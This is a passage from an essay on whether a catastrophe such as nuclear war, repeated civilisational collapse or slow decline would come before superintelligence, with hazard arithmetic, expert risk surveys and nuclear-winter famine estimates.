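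The conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop even with endless effort. Or people might never develop a technology within their reach, even though research in general continued.

Bostrom's proviso resembles Chalmers's "absent defeaters", but it makes fewer exceptions. Suppose governments permanently ban AI research everywhere but leave the rest of science alone. Development efforts have not ceased, so by Bostrom's conjecture people will still become able to build superintelligence. If the ban prevents that forever, Bostrom is wrong. Chalmers would not be wrong, because his claim makes an exception for motivational defeaters such as this ban.

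A collapse that interrupted research for a thousand years would not affect Bostrom's conjecture, because he sets no deadline and research that resumes has not effectively ceased. Chalmers does set a deadline, so he would need his "absent defeaters" clause to excuse the delay. Chalmers also concludes that superintelligence will actually exist, whereas Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

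The conjecture sets no deadline, so we cannot use it to predict whether superintelligence will come before a catastrophe. It suggests that little short of extinction or a permanent end to research could prevent superintelligence forever, but few people who worry about the next hundred years are asking whether it could be prevented permanently.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) is Vinge's notes for a talk he gave to the Long Now Foundation that February. In his first explanation, which involves no disaster, nobody works out how to write the necessary software. Larger and larger projects fail more and more spectacularly, until customers abandon them. Demand for faster chips falls because no one can exploit them, so manufacturers slow down and materials research stagnates. In 2040, ageing enthusiasts are still asking where the singularity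 is. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

Chipmakers in this story lose interest because the software has already failed, though this may look like disinclination. Even with unlimited free chips, the developers would not know what to run on them. The obstacle is therefore structural, so Chalmers could not appeal to the clause about defeaters. Later developments have weakened the scenario, though. One of Vinge's symptoms was that creating software would remain a job for software engineering, but AI now does part of that work.

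Vinge then described three longer futures, all starting from the Age of Failed Dreams. In the talk, the singularity has already failed before any catastrophe occurs, and its absence makes catastrophe more likely.

This is clearest in the scenario "A Return to MADness", named after mutually assured destruction, the doctrine under which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening annihilation. In the Long Now Foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), environmental stress that a singularity might have cured drives nations back to nuclear confrontation. One "bad afternoon" returns humanity to the Stone Age, and it then gradually dies out. The war causes collapse and deep regression first, and extinction later. An observer a century after the war would not yet know whether it had blocked superintelligence forever or delayed it.

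If the same war happened while AI developers were succeeding, it would be a situational defeater. In *MADness*, Vinge (2013) singled out war between great nations as the known threat that is both likely within the next few decades and capable of destroying civilisation.

In the "Golden Age", Vinge's optimistic scenario, world population falls peacefully to about 3 billion, living standards become high everywhere, and people have thousands of years to catch up with discoveries they had missed. It is the closest of his three scenarios to stagnation, although he drew a slight rise in both power and population at the far end. He still thought it reasonable that the species would eventually become something greater, perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years. The Golden Age would weaken Chalmers' argument more than a nuclear war would, because the argument allows for defeaters such as war and this scenario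 contains none.

In Vinge's "Wheel of Time" scenario, disasters and recoveries follow one another. He expected megadisasters sooner or later, even with the best planning, because the Earth is dynamic and human technology is destructive. He feared that this future was "much more plausible" than the Golden Age. According to Long Now's summary, he thought it the most probable of his three scenarios, but in his notes he compares it only with the Golden Age, and he also calls a return to mutually assured destruction "very plausible". He had already told Prometheus, a science fiction quarterly, in 1999 that he was "relatively pessimistic" about a humanity that got stuck technologically, although he thought it could recover quite fast from a crash that left survivors.

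Even so, Vinge had not given up on the singularity. His notes call it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future", and Vinge (2010) repeated the judgement in a later talk and kept to his 1993 dates. Long Now's summary leaves out "non-catastrophic", which makes the claim stronger. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 60 percent, the singularity 30 percent and everything else 10 percent can agree with Vinge's sentence but not with the summary. His forecast was conditional on no catastrophe happening, which is close to Chalmers's position but with a much earlier date.

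### Repeated collapses that end short of AI

The Wheel of Time scenario is harder to assess if we drop the assumption that AI software fails, and suppose instead that people could build AI but each civilisation falls before doing so. Vinge's diagrams don't help, because they plot technological power against population and leave out time. He admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles", except that the worst disasters could probably kill everyone.

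Bostrom argues that the cycle of collapse and recovery cannot last forever. Whatever causes the collapses would have to strike every advanced civilisation, including any that foresaw it, without ever killing everyone. He calls this a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism". If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough, the cycles will eventually stop with probability one.

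He adds that this holds only if the chance does not shrink too fast from one cycle to the next. If it is 1/4 in the first cycle, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is an even chance that the cycles never end. Something like this could happen if each civilisation used up fuel that the next one needed.

"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. Suppose that reaching AI after a collapse takes 300 uninterrupted years, roughly the time from the early steam engines to the present. Suppose also that any new collapse sends people back to the beginning. Let *h* be the annual hazard of collapse, meaning the probability of a collapse in a given year if none has happened before. The chance that an attempt succeeds is (1 − *h*)³⁰⁰, and the average wait for the first success is ((1 − *h*)⁻³⁰⁰ − 1)/*h* years.

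| Annual hazard of collapse | Chance that an attempt reaches AI | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 350 years |
| 0.5% | 22% | 700 years |
| 1% | 5% | 1,900 years |
| 2% | 0.2% | 21,000 years |

The figures are only illustrations, and they are too pessimistic if survivors keep books and machines that shorten the next attempt. They still show how Bostrom could be right that the cycles end, even if superintelligence is not reached within Chalmers' period. They also assume that someone always survives. If one disaster in twenty killed everyone, at a hazard of 1 percent humanity would be about as likely to die out as to ever reach AI.

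Repeated collapses also pose a problem for the definition of a defeater. The test is whether people would have built superintelligence if the event had not occurred. But if one collapse had not occurred, the next would probably have stopped them anyway, so no single collapse passes. The sensible solution is to apply the test to the whole series. Without any of the collapses, people would have built superintelligence, so together they are a situational defeater.

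### Decline without a disaster

A society can also lose its abilities so gradually that nobody notices a catastrophe. If the world's productive capacity shrank by 1 percent a year, it would halve in about seventy years and fall to 37 percent of its original level after a century. No single year would look alarming, because ordinary booms and slumps are larger. The geographer Jared Diamond calls this "creeping normalcy". As Bostrom recounts the idea, people accept in small steps an outcome they would have resisted if it had come all at once.

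The anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a mechanism that could produce such a decline. Societies solve their supply problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, infrastructure and armies, and each addition brings a smaller return than the last. Societies that fail to scale back eventually collapse. Bostrom doubts that this would hold technology at a plateau, because the decisive technologies may not need a society much more complex than today's. That is a fair reply to predictions of stagnation, but it is less reassuring about regression, in which society would lose some of the complexity it already has.

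Slow decline can be a defeater even if no single event causes it, because the unfavourable circumstances Chalmers speaks of can worsen gradually. The defeater is situational if researchers would have carried on with the money and equipment of an earlier generation, and at least partly motivational if the decline came about because people stopped caring about science.

Such a decline has no clear date on which it begins to block superintelligence. It does so once the society loses anything that AI development requires, which could happen early. An advanced chip factory is so expensive that it needs customers all over the world, so people might lose the ability to run one while still living comfortably in most other ways.

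The main weakness of slow decline as a defeater is that it may leave developers enough time to build superintelligence. If the world's productive ability fell by 1 percent a year, 82 percent would remain after two decades and 13 percent after two centuries. Population decline is broadly similar, taking generations to shrink a workforce drastically. Developers who were twenty years from superintelligence would probably finish before either decline stopped them, whereas a nuclear war could stop them in any of those years.

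## The argument that catastrophe will come first

Jesse Prinz and the AI researcher Drew McDermott brought up catastrophe in their commentaries on Chalmers' article. Chalmers counted Prinz among three mild sceptics about the singularity and McDermott among about seven wholehearted ones. In his brief 2012 replies to them, he does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

### Prinz on self-destruction and simulation

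Prinz suggested that people may destroy themselves before they build superintelligence, by disease as well as by weapons or environmental damage. Chalmers replied only that his conclusion holds absent defeaters. This reply is consistent, but it does not rebut Prinz. Someone could accept all three of Chalmers' premises and still expect that nobody will ever build superintelligence, because they think a defeater is more likely than not. Settling that disagreement would require estimating the probabilities.

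Prinz's other argument starts from Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), which argues that at least one of three claims is true: humans will very probably die out before they reach a posthuman stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever simulate their own evolutionary history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Prinz adds that if a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and its superintelligent beings have created simulated people who far outnumber unsimulated ones. He concludes that we are probably simulated, and he expects our creators to destroy us before we can threaten them.

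Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but doubts that our creators would destroy us. The main danger to them is "leakage", in which something inside a simulation affects the world outside. He thinks this danger is greatest when someone is observing the simulation, and he expects most simulations to run unobserved. If creators can prevent leakage from unobserved simulations, they have little reason to end ours.

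Both this reply and the claim it disputes are guesses about how unknown beings behave. Prinz's two arguments also rest on different assumptions. If civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves, there are few simulators and little reason to think that we are simulated. If they usually survive, we may well be simulated, and the threat comes from our creators. Either assumption leads to Prinz's catastrophe, but the second does so only if simulators destroy worlds like ours.

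On Prinz's account, simulators act when their creatures are about to become a threat. The danger from them would therefore also not build up year by year, as the danger of nuclear war does, and building superintelligence sooner would only bring the end forward. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* examines the related possibility that simulators would end our universe because people had developed simulation technology or run experiments to test whether the world is a simulation. That could happen well before superintelligence. There is no record from which to estimate such risks, so the probabilities below cover only ordinary catastrophes.

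### McDermott on what deserves attention

According to Chalmers's summary, *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (McDermott, 2012) argues that it is a bad idea to think or talk much about the singularity, because environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war is a more important topic. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said much the same about our dependence on the Internet. Chalmers replied that a topic does not become unimportant because another is more important. He thought that if there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment.

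Chalmers' reply addresses the claim about attention, but how much attention an event deserves is weak evidence of whether it will come first. A nuclear war could deserve more attention than anything else because of how many people it would kill, even if it were unlikely to happen this century.

McDermott's sequence matters for estimating the risk because its two disasters are connected. If environmental breakdown makes nuclear war more likely, a forecaster who studies war alone may underestimate the risk. Adding separate estimates for the two disasters can overstate the total, because futures that contain both are counted twice.

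McDermott also saw little reason to think AI++ is possible, although he was willing to allow AI+. This structural objection does not combine well with the one about catastrophe, because anyone who predicts that catastrophe will come first has to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that people would otherwise have reached AI++.

### Four premises

Even people who think advanced AI is close leave room for a catastrophe. Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* reports an interview in which Bostrom said the world appears to be on track for AI as intelligent as humans, but added that civilisation "might destroy itself in some other way". To get from this possibility to the prediction that catastrophe will *probably* come first takes four premises:

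1. A severe catastrophe is likely enough in any given year.
2. It would block AI development and not just delay it.
3. Superintelligence is far enough off for the risk to accumulate.
4. Progress in AI does not itself remove the risk.

Conclusion: a catastrophe will probably prevent superintelligence.

These premises are matters of degree, and a strong version of one can make up for a weak version of another. A small yearly risk of catastrophe is enough if superintelligence is five hundred years away, while a large one may not be enough if superintelligence is five years away. But the argument needs every premise to hold to some degree. If every disaster set the work back by only a decade, even frequent disasters would delay superintelligence without preventing it.

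The first two premises together determine the annual chance of a *blocking* catastrophe. If a severe catastrophe has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, and one in five would block superintelligence, then the annual chance of a blocking one is 0.1 percent. The second step is easy to miss because most published estimates cover deaths but not what the survivors could still build.

### The arithmetic

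Let *c* be the annual probability of a blocking catastrophe, and let *T* be the number of years until superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe is 1 − *c* in one year and (1 − *c*)ᵀ over all *T* years. The chance that catastrophe comes first is therefore 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵀ.

| Annual hazard *c* | *T* = 5 years | *T* = 20 years | *T* = 100 years | *T* = 300 years |
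|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39% | 78% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| *Hazard at which the chances are even* | 13% | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.23% |

The last row gives the yearly hazard above which a blocking catastrophe is more likely than not to come before superintelligence. This threshold is about 13 percent if superintelligence is five years away, which is well above any usual estimate for nuclear war, and 0.7 percent if superintelligence is a century away.

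The result is roughly *c* multiplied by *T* as long as it is small, so an error in the date matters as much as an error in the hazard. A hazard of 1 percent a year over twenty years and one of 0.1 percent a year over two hundred years both give about 18 percent.

The table also shows how much danger Chalmers' cautious time frame adds. At a hazard of 0.5 percent, the chance that catastrophe comes first is under 10 percent if superintelligence is twenty years away, but 78 percent if it is three hundred years away. Allowing more time makes his conclusion safer as he words it, but it also means the conclusion implies less about what will actually happen.

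Three hundred years, however, is the far end of his range. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist before 2100, so the column for a hundred years is closer to what he expected.

### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows *T*, and a simple way to allow for this is to give superintelligence an annual hazard too, *a*, which is the chance that it arrives in a given year if neither event has happened yet. If both hazards are constant and small, the chance that catastrophe comes first is *c*/(*c* + *a*), because the chances of the two events are in the ratio *c* to *a* every year. With *c* at 0.5 percent and *a* at 5 percent, catastrophe has a one in eleven chance of coming first.

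*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the same formula to model which would come first in a much earlier period, the extinction of early humans or the appearance of people able to study their own past.

On this model, catastrophe is more likely to come first only if *c* is greater than *a*. The model gives lower risks than the table for the same average wait. If superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is a hundred years, and a hazard of 0.5 percent a year gives catastrophe a 33 percent chance of coming first, compared with 39 percent when the date is fixed. For an average wait of three hundred years, the chance is 60 percent, compared with 78 percent for a fixed date. The risks are lower because an early arrival avoids more danger than an equally late one adds, as the extra decades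 are dangerous only if catastrophe has not already happened.

A constant *a* is not very realistic, since it makes superintelligence as likely next year as in any later year. If researchers are making progress, *a* should rise. For the same average wait, a rising *a* usually makes very early and very late arrivals less likely, which moves the answer back towards the one in the table.

Uncertainty about *c* has a similar effect. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent a year, and that superintelligence is a century away. The chance that catastrophe comes first is then either 9.5 or 63 percent, which averages to about 36 percent. Averaging the two hazards first, to 0.55 percent a year, would overstate that chance at 42 percent. The higher hazard adds less risk than its size suggests because the world can be destroyed only once, so the chance of catastrophe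 over a century rises less than proportionally with the hazard.

The fourth premise determines whether *c* can be treated as constant. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.5 percent and halves every twenty years, perhaps because AI helps to detect epidemics or prevent wars. The total risk then never exceeds about 14 percent, however long superintelligence takes. With a constant hazard, it would pass 50 percent after 139 years and keep rising. AI could also increase the hazard, in which case the table would understate the risk. The total risk over a given wait depends on the average hazard, so a decade of extreme danger followed by a long calm can be equivalent to a moderate hazard throughout.

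### The bound on natural extinction

Natural extinction is a small part of *c*, and there is a long record from which to estimate its risk. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if the annual risk of natural extinction were high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how high that risk could be before such long survival became implausible. At 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they regard any higher risk as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, which makes higher risks unlikely. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the annual risk that gives a one in ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

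The method has the advantage of covering causes of extinction nobody has thought of, because our ancestors survived every threat they faced, known or unknown. Even the weakest of these limits allows only about a 2 percent chance of natural extinction over three centuries.

The calculation could be biased, because only survivors can carry it out. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that studies its past will find a long record, however dangerous its world was. The three researchers tested several models of this effect. If science depends on a single chance step, the bias is small, because the few lineages that reached science in a very dangerous world would have done so quickly, by luck, and would find a short record. Under this model the strictest limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2, even if the step is extremely improbable. The limit no longer holds if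 science takes a very long and nearly fixed time to develop, but the researchers find that implausible, because chance plays some part in almost every biological and cultural process.

The bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, which our ancestors did not face. It also applies only to extinction. Humanity's survival does not rule out past natural disasters that killed nine people in ten, and it cannot show how such disasters would affect chip factories, which hunter-gatherers did not have. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, the risk researcher Seth Baum has raised the related concern that natural events may do more harm now than in the past because modern civilisation is fragile in ways that earlier societies were not.

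Very large natural disasters are rare. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that eruptions on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. Even at the highest rate, the chance of one in the next three centuries is about 0.5 percent. So if catastrophe is likely to come first, the cause will almost certainly be something people do.

### Estimates of the total risk

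Human-made risks have no comparable record, so the estimates are mostly expert judgement. The best known are in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. As in Bostrom's definition, this includes a collapse without recovery as well as extinction. Ord meant his figures to convey only "the right order of magnitude".

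A much larger group made forecasts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants spent months exchanging arguments. They forecast both *extinction*, which the organisers defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and *catastrophe*, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's.

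| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% die, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

(The rows do not add up to the totals, partly because Ord's total includes other causes and the tournament asked about the total separately.)

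The estimate in the nuclear row depends heavily on which event one counts. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more than fifty times as likely as extinction through nuclear weapons. Extinction would certainly block superintelligence unless machines could already carry on alone, but the death of a tenth of humanity might only delay it. The right value of *c* for nuclear war could therefore lie almost anywhere between the two figures, depending on how fast the survivors recovered. It could even be higher than both, since a war might destroy the chip industry while killing fewer than one person in ten.

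A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked experts about catastrophes that kill over 10 percent of humanity. Assuming AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10 percent chance of one related to AI. These forecasts do not apply if AI development slows down, so they are hard to use as evidence for someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away.

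If the risk is spread evenly over the years, Ord's total implies an annual hazard of about 0.18 percent. The superforecasters' figures imply about 0.12 percent for catastrophe and 0.013 percent for extinction, and the expert estimates in the newer survey imply about 0.2 percent. The superforecasters also gave figures for 2030 and 2050, which imply that the catastrophe hazard stays between roughly 0.1 and 0.15 percent a year throughout the century. A constant hazard is therefore a fair simplification of what they believed.

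### Taking out the risk from AI

These totals include disasters that superintelligence itself would cause, which do not belong in *c*. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total and about two thirds of the risk in the newer survey. Without it, Ord's one in six falls to about one in fifteen, the superforecasters' 9 percent to about 7, and the newer survey's 15 percent to about 5. All three then imply an annual hazard of 0.07 to 0.09 percent. The estimates agree less closely than these rates suggest, because Ord's figure is for the permanent loss of humanity's potential, while the others include disasters from which the world might recover in a generation.

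Excluding every AI-related disaster from the defeaters goes slightly too far. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how AI systems much weaker than superintelligence could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by escalating a military crisis or speeding up dangerous biological research. Such a disaster could stop AI development before superintelligence, which would make it a defeater.

At an annual hazard of 0.07 to 0.09 percent, the chance that catastrophe comes first is under 2 percent if superintelligence is twenty years away, and 7 to 9 percent if it is a century away. The true hazard would have to be about eight times as high for catastrophe to be the more likely outcome within a century. Over three centuries the chance rises to about 19 to 24 percent, assuming that estimates for this century also apply to later ones.

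### How much the estimates are worth

There are good reasons to distrust these figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that research on human extinction has to deal with extremely rare events, unprecedented developments or interacting risks, and often with more than one of these at once. A list of separate causes can easily miss an interaction such as McDermott's environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. David Thorstad, the philosopher who argued for diminishing returns in AI, however, considers Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics too high.

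Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The specialists' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 2.13 percent. If the specialists' greater pessimism is mainly about what advanced AI would do, it gives little support to the claim that catastrophe will come before superintelligence.

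Early results have not shown which group to trust. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Forecasts that run to 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Hadshar notes that those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. That might mean they were better forecasters, or only that they knew their colleagues' opinions.

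Older estimates were higher. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, put the overall chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 percent, or about 0.23 percent a year. This is the most pessimistic of these estimates, but it makes catastrophe as likely as superintelligence only over three hundred years, Chalmers' slowest timetable. Most of that 19 percent came from emerging or future technologies, so a world that took three centuries to develop them might not face the same risk in the meantime.

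## Nuclear war and the loss of chip factories

AI development depends on a small number of factories, machines and specialists. A naval blockade could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips while killing hardly anyone. A war could also kill a hundred million people in countries that make no such chips. The risk to AI development therefore depends on where a war would happen and what it would destroy, as well as how likely it is.

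### How likely a nuclear war is

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, or about 0.26 and 0.05 percent a year over twenty years. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. Participants who worried more pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of the weapons and the weakening of treaties, while those who worried less thought that deterrence had worked for a long time and that most nuclear states would act rationally.

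The median expert also gave China a 25 percent chance of invading Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The experts thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave it only a 5 percent chance. If the Taiwan figures are taken literally, China invades in a quarter of possible futures and those futures carry twice the average risk, so they account for half of the total. That is hard to reconcile with the same experts' view that the risk is spread fairly evenly over five rivalries (Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran). The medians are probably too rough to multiply together with much confidence.

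Other estimates are up to forty times as high, mostly because they are about different events. Williams and colleagues list several earlier surveys, and Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters.

| Event | Who made the estimate | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security specialists, 2005 | 2.2% |
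| Any nuclear war | Rethink Priorities | 1.1% |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 0.68% |
| Nuclear war between the US and Russia | Rethink Priorities | 0.38% |
| At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 0.26% |
| At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% |
| At least 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 12 specialists, 2022 | 0.11% |
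| At least 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% |

Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a war that killed about 800 million people the same annual probability that superforecasters in 2024 gave a war that killed 10 million. These estimates are hard to reconcile, so even a group with a good record may be several times too high or too low.

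No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a span of 81 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has not occurred in the record, adds one imaginary year with nuclear use and one without. That gives 1 in 83, or 1.2 percent a year. The record sets no lower limit on the hazard, because 81 years without nuclear use would be expected even if the true hazard were 0.01 percent a year, but it is evidence against very high hazards. At 2.8 percent a year, the chance of going 81 years without nuclear use would be one in ten. It would be about 1 in 80,000 at 13 percent a year, the hazard at which catastrophe would be as likely as not to come before a superintelligence that is five years away.

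The world may have avoided global nuclear war only by luck, and near misses are the main evidence for this. Tegmark (2015) argues in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that such a war might already have happened without individuals such as Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Arkhipov was a Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Petrov was on duty in 1983 when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and he correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

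Near misses can be turned into a yearly risk of nuclear war by multiplying how often such crises occur by the chance that each leads to war, but that chance is hard to estimate. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* reports that President Kennedy put the odds during the Cuban crisis between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred. Both men had taken part in the deliberations over the crisis. If a crisis that dangerous comes once in forty years, Kennedy's lower figure implies a risk of 0.8 percent a year and Bundy's implies 0.025 percent.

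Brookings concludes that even superforecasters cannot reliably estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war, because they too need a good estimate of how often it normally happens, and nobody has one. This is a strong reason to ignore the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 percent a year. We can still draw rougher conclusions without a theory of crises. For example, 81 years with no nuclear war make a probability of 13 percent a year very implausible.

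Short-term forecasts are no more consistent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) collects forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. One group of forecasters put the chance of a Russian detonation there within a year at 16 percent, and another put it at 5 percent. According to *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026), American agencies saw a 50 percent chance of nuclear use if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never threatened Crimea, so that estimate was not tested.

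The newest surveys add less than their headlines suggest. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 percent of 447 strategists and foresight specialists expect a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years. That share would be the same whether they thought it only just likely or certain, so it is not an estimate of probability. A small play-money market, Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, stood at 2 percent in May. In October a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* warned of a "non-zero" risk that nuclear war and famine would end humanity this century, but its figures came from the forecasting tournament of 2022, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026).

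### Arms control in 2026

All the detailed estimates were made before the last limits on the largest arsenals expired. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. According to Manifold, Russia no longer considered its obligations binding. The treaty had also reduced the risk of miscalculation. Without it, an analyst who sees an early-warning satellite go blind has less reason to assume a malfunction.

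Nuclear arsenals are growing again after decades of decline. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The institute considers the risk of escalation higher than at any time since the Cold War. Some governments without nuclear weapons are reconsidering whether to acquire them, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025). In a survey by Aylward and colleagues, 85 percent of respondents expect at least one new nuclear state within ten years.

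It is hard to say how much this raises the risk. If the risk is now double the experts' 2024 estimate, the chance of a war that kills 10 million people is about 0.5 percent a year, or 10 percent over twenty years.

### From detonations to famine

The blasts would kill far fewer people than the hunger that might follow. A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to start fires across a wide area. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air sucks in wind from all sides. A firestorm can carry black soot to the stratosphere, ten kilometres or more up, where no rain washes it out. Sunlight then warms the soot and makes it rise further, and it spreads around the world and stays up for years.

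The soot makes the surface below darker, colder and drier. Frosts shorten the growing season and harvests fail, first in the northern countries that export much of the world's grain. Governments stop exports to feed their own people, and people in countries that depend on imports starve.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) quantified this chain for wars of different sizes. They ran the soot from each war through a climate model, fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people the remaining food could keep alive if international food trade stopped.

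| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Every row describes a war between India and Pakistan except the last, which describes a war between the United States and Russia, with their allies. The calories from the world's crops fall by about 7 percent over the first five years in the smallest war, and by about 90 percent within four years in the largest. Medical journals have widely repeated these results. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, a 2025 editorial, warns that 2 percent of the world's arsenal could starve more than two billion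 people, which matches the third row.

Soot from a nuclear war would block ultraviolet light at first, but it would also destroy the ozone that normally absorbs it. As the sky cleared, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground than before the war, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), and in one simulation the increase reaches about 40 percent by the eighth or ninth year.

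The weakest step in the argument is the claim that enough soot would stay in the atmosphere to change the climate. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the smallest of these wars in 2018, using a detailed model of a single explosion and its fire. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the climate hardly changed. Robock's group objected that the simulation stopped the fire too early and was based on an American suburb with little to burn, whereas an Indian or Pakistani city centre would have far more. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the outcome depended mainly on the amount of fuel per square metre.

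Few real cases show whether fires from a nuclear war would send smoke into the stratosphere. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not. Wildfires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it further, as nuclear winter theory predicts, but cities of concrete and asphalt may burn differently from forests.

In June 2025, the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, an independent assessment requested by the US Congress. It concludes that uncertainty is greatest near the start of the chain of effects, in the fires and their emissions, and near its end, where the outcome depends on what people do. Uncertainty also accumulates from one step to the next. The report does not settle the scientific dispute, and it recommends that several research groups run the same scenarios and compare their models.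 It does not cover radioactive fallout. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as still divided.

Xia assumes that trade stops completely and that the largest war uses 4,400 warheads, and both assumptions raise the death toll. New START allowed the United States and Russia a combined total of about 3,100 deployed strategic warheads. They have enough in storage to reach 4,400, but loading them takes time.

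### Deaths, extinction and what would survive

More than a billion people survive even in Xia's worst case. Australia and New Zealand fare best, because they normally export food and the southern oceans would moderate the cold. For humans to go extinct, the famine would have to reach every such place and continue until even the last few thousand people could not feed themselves by farming or fishing.

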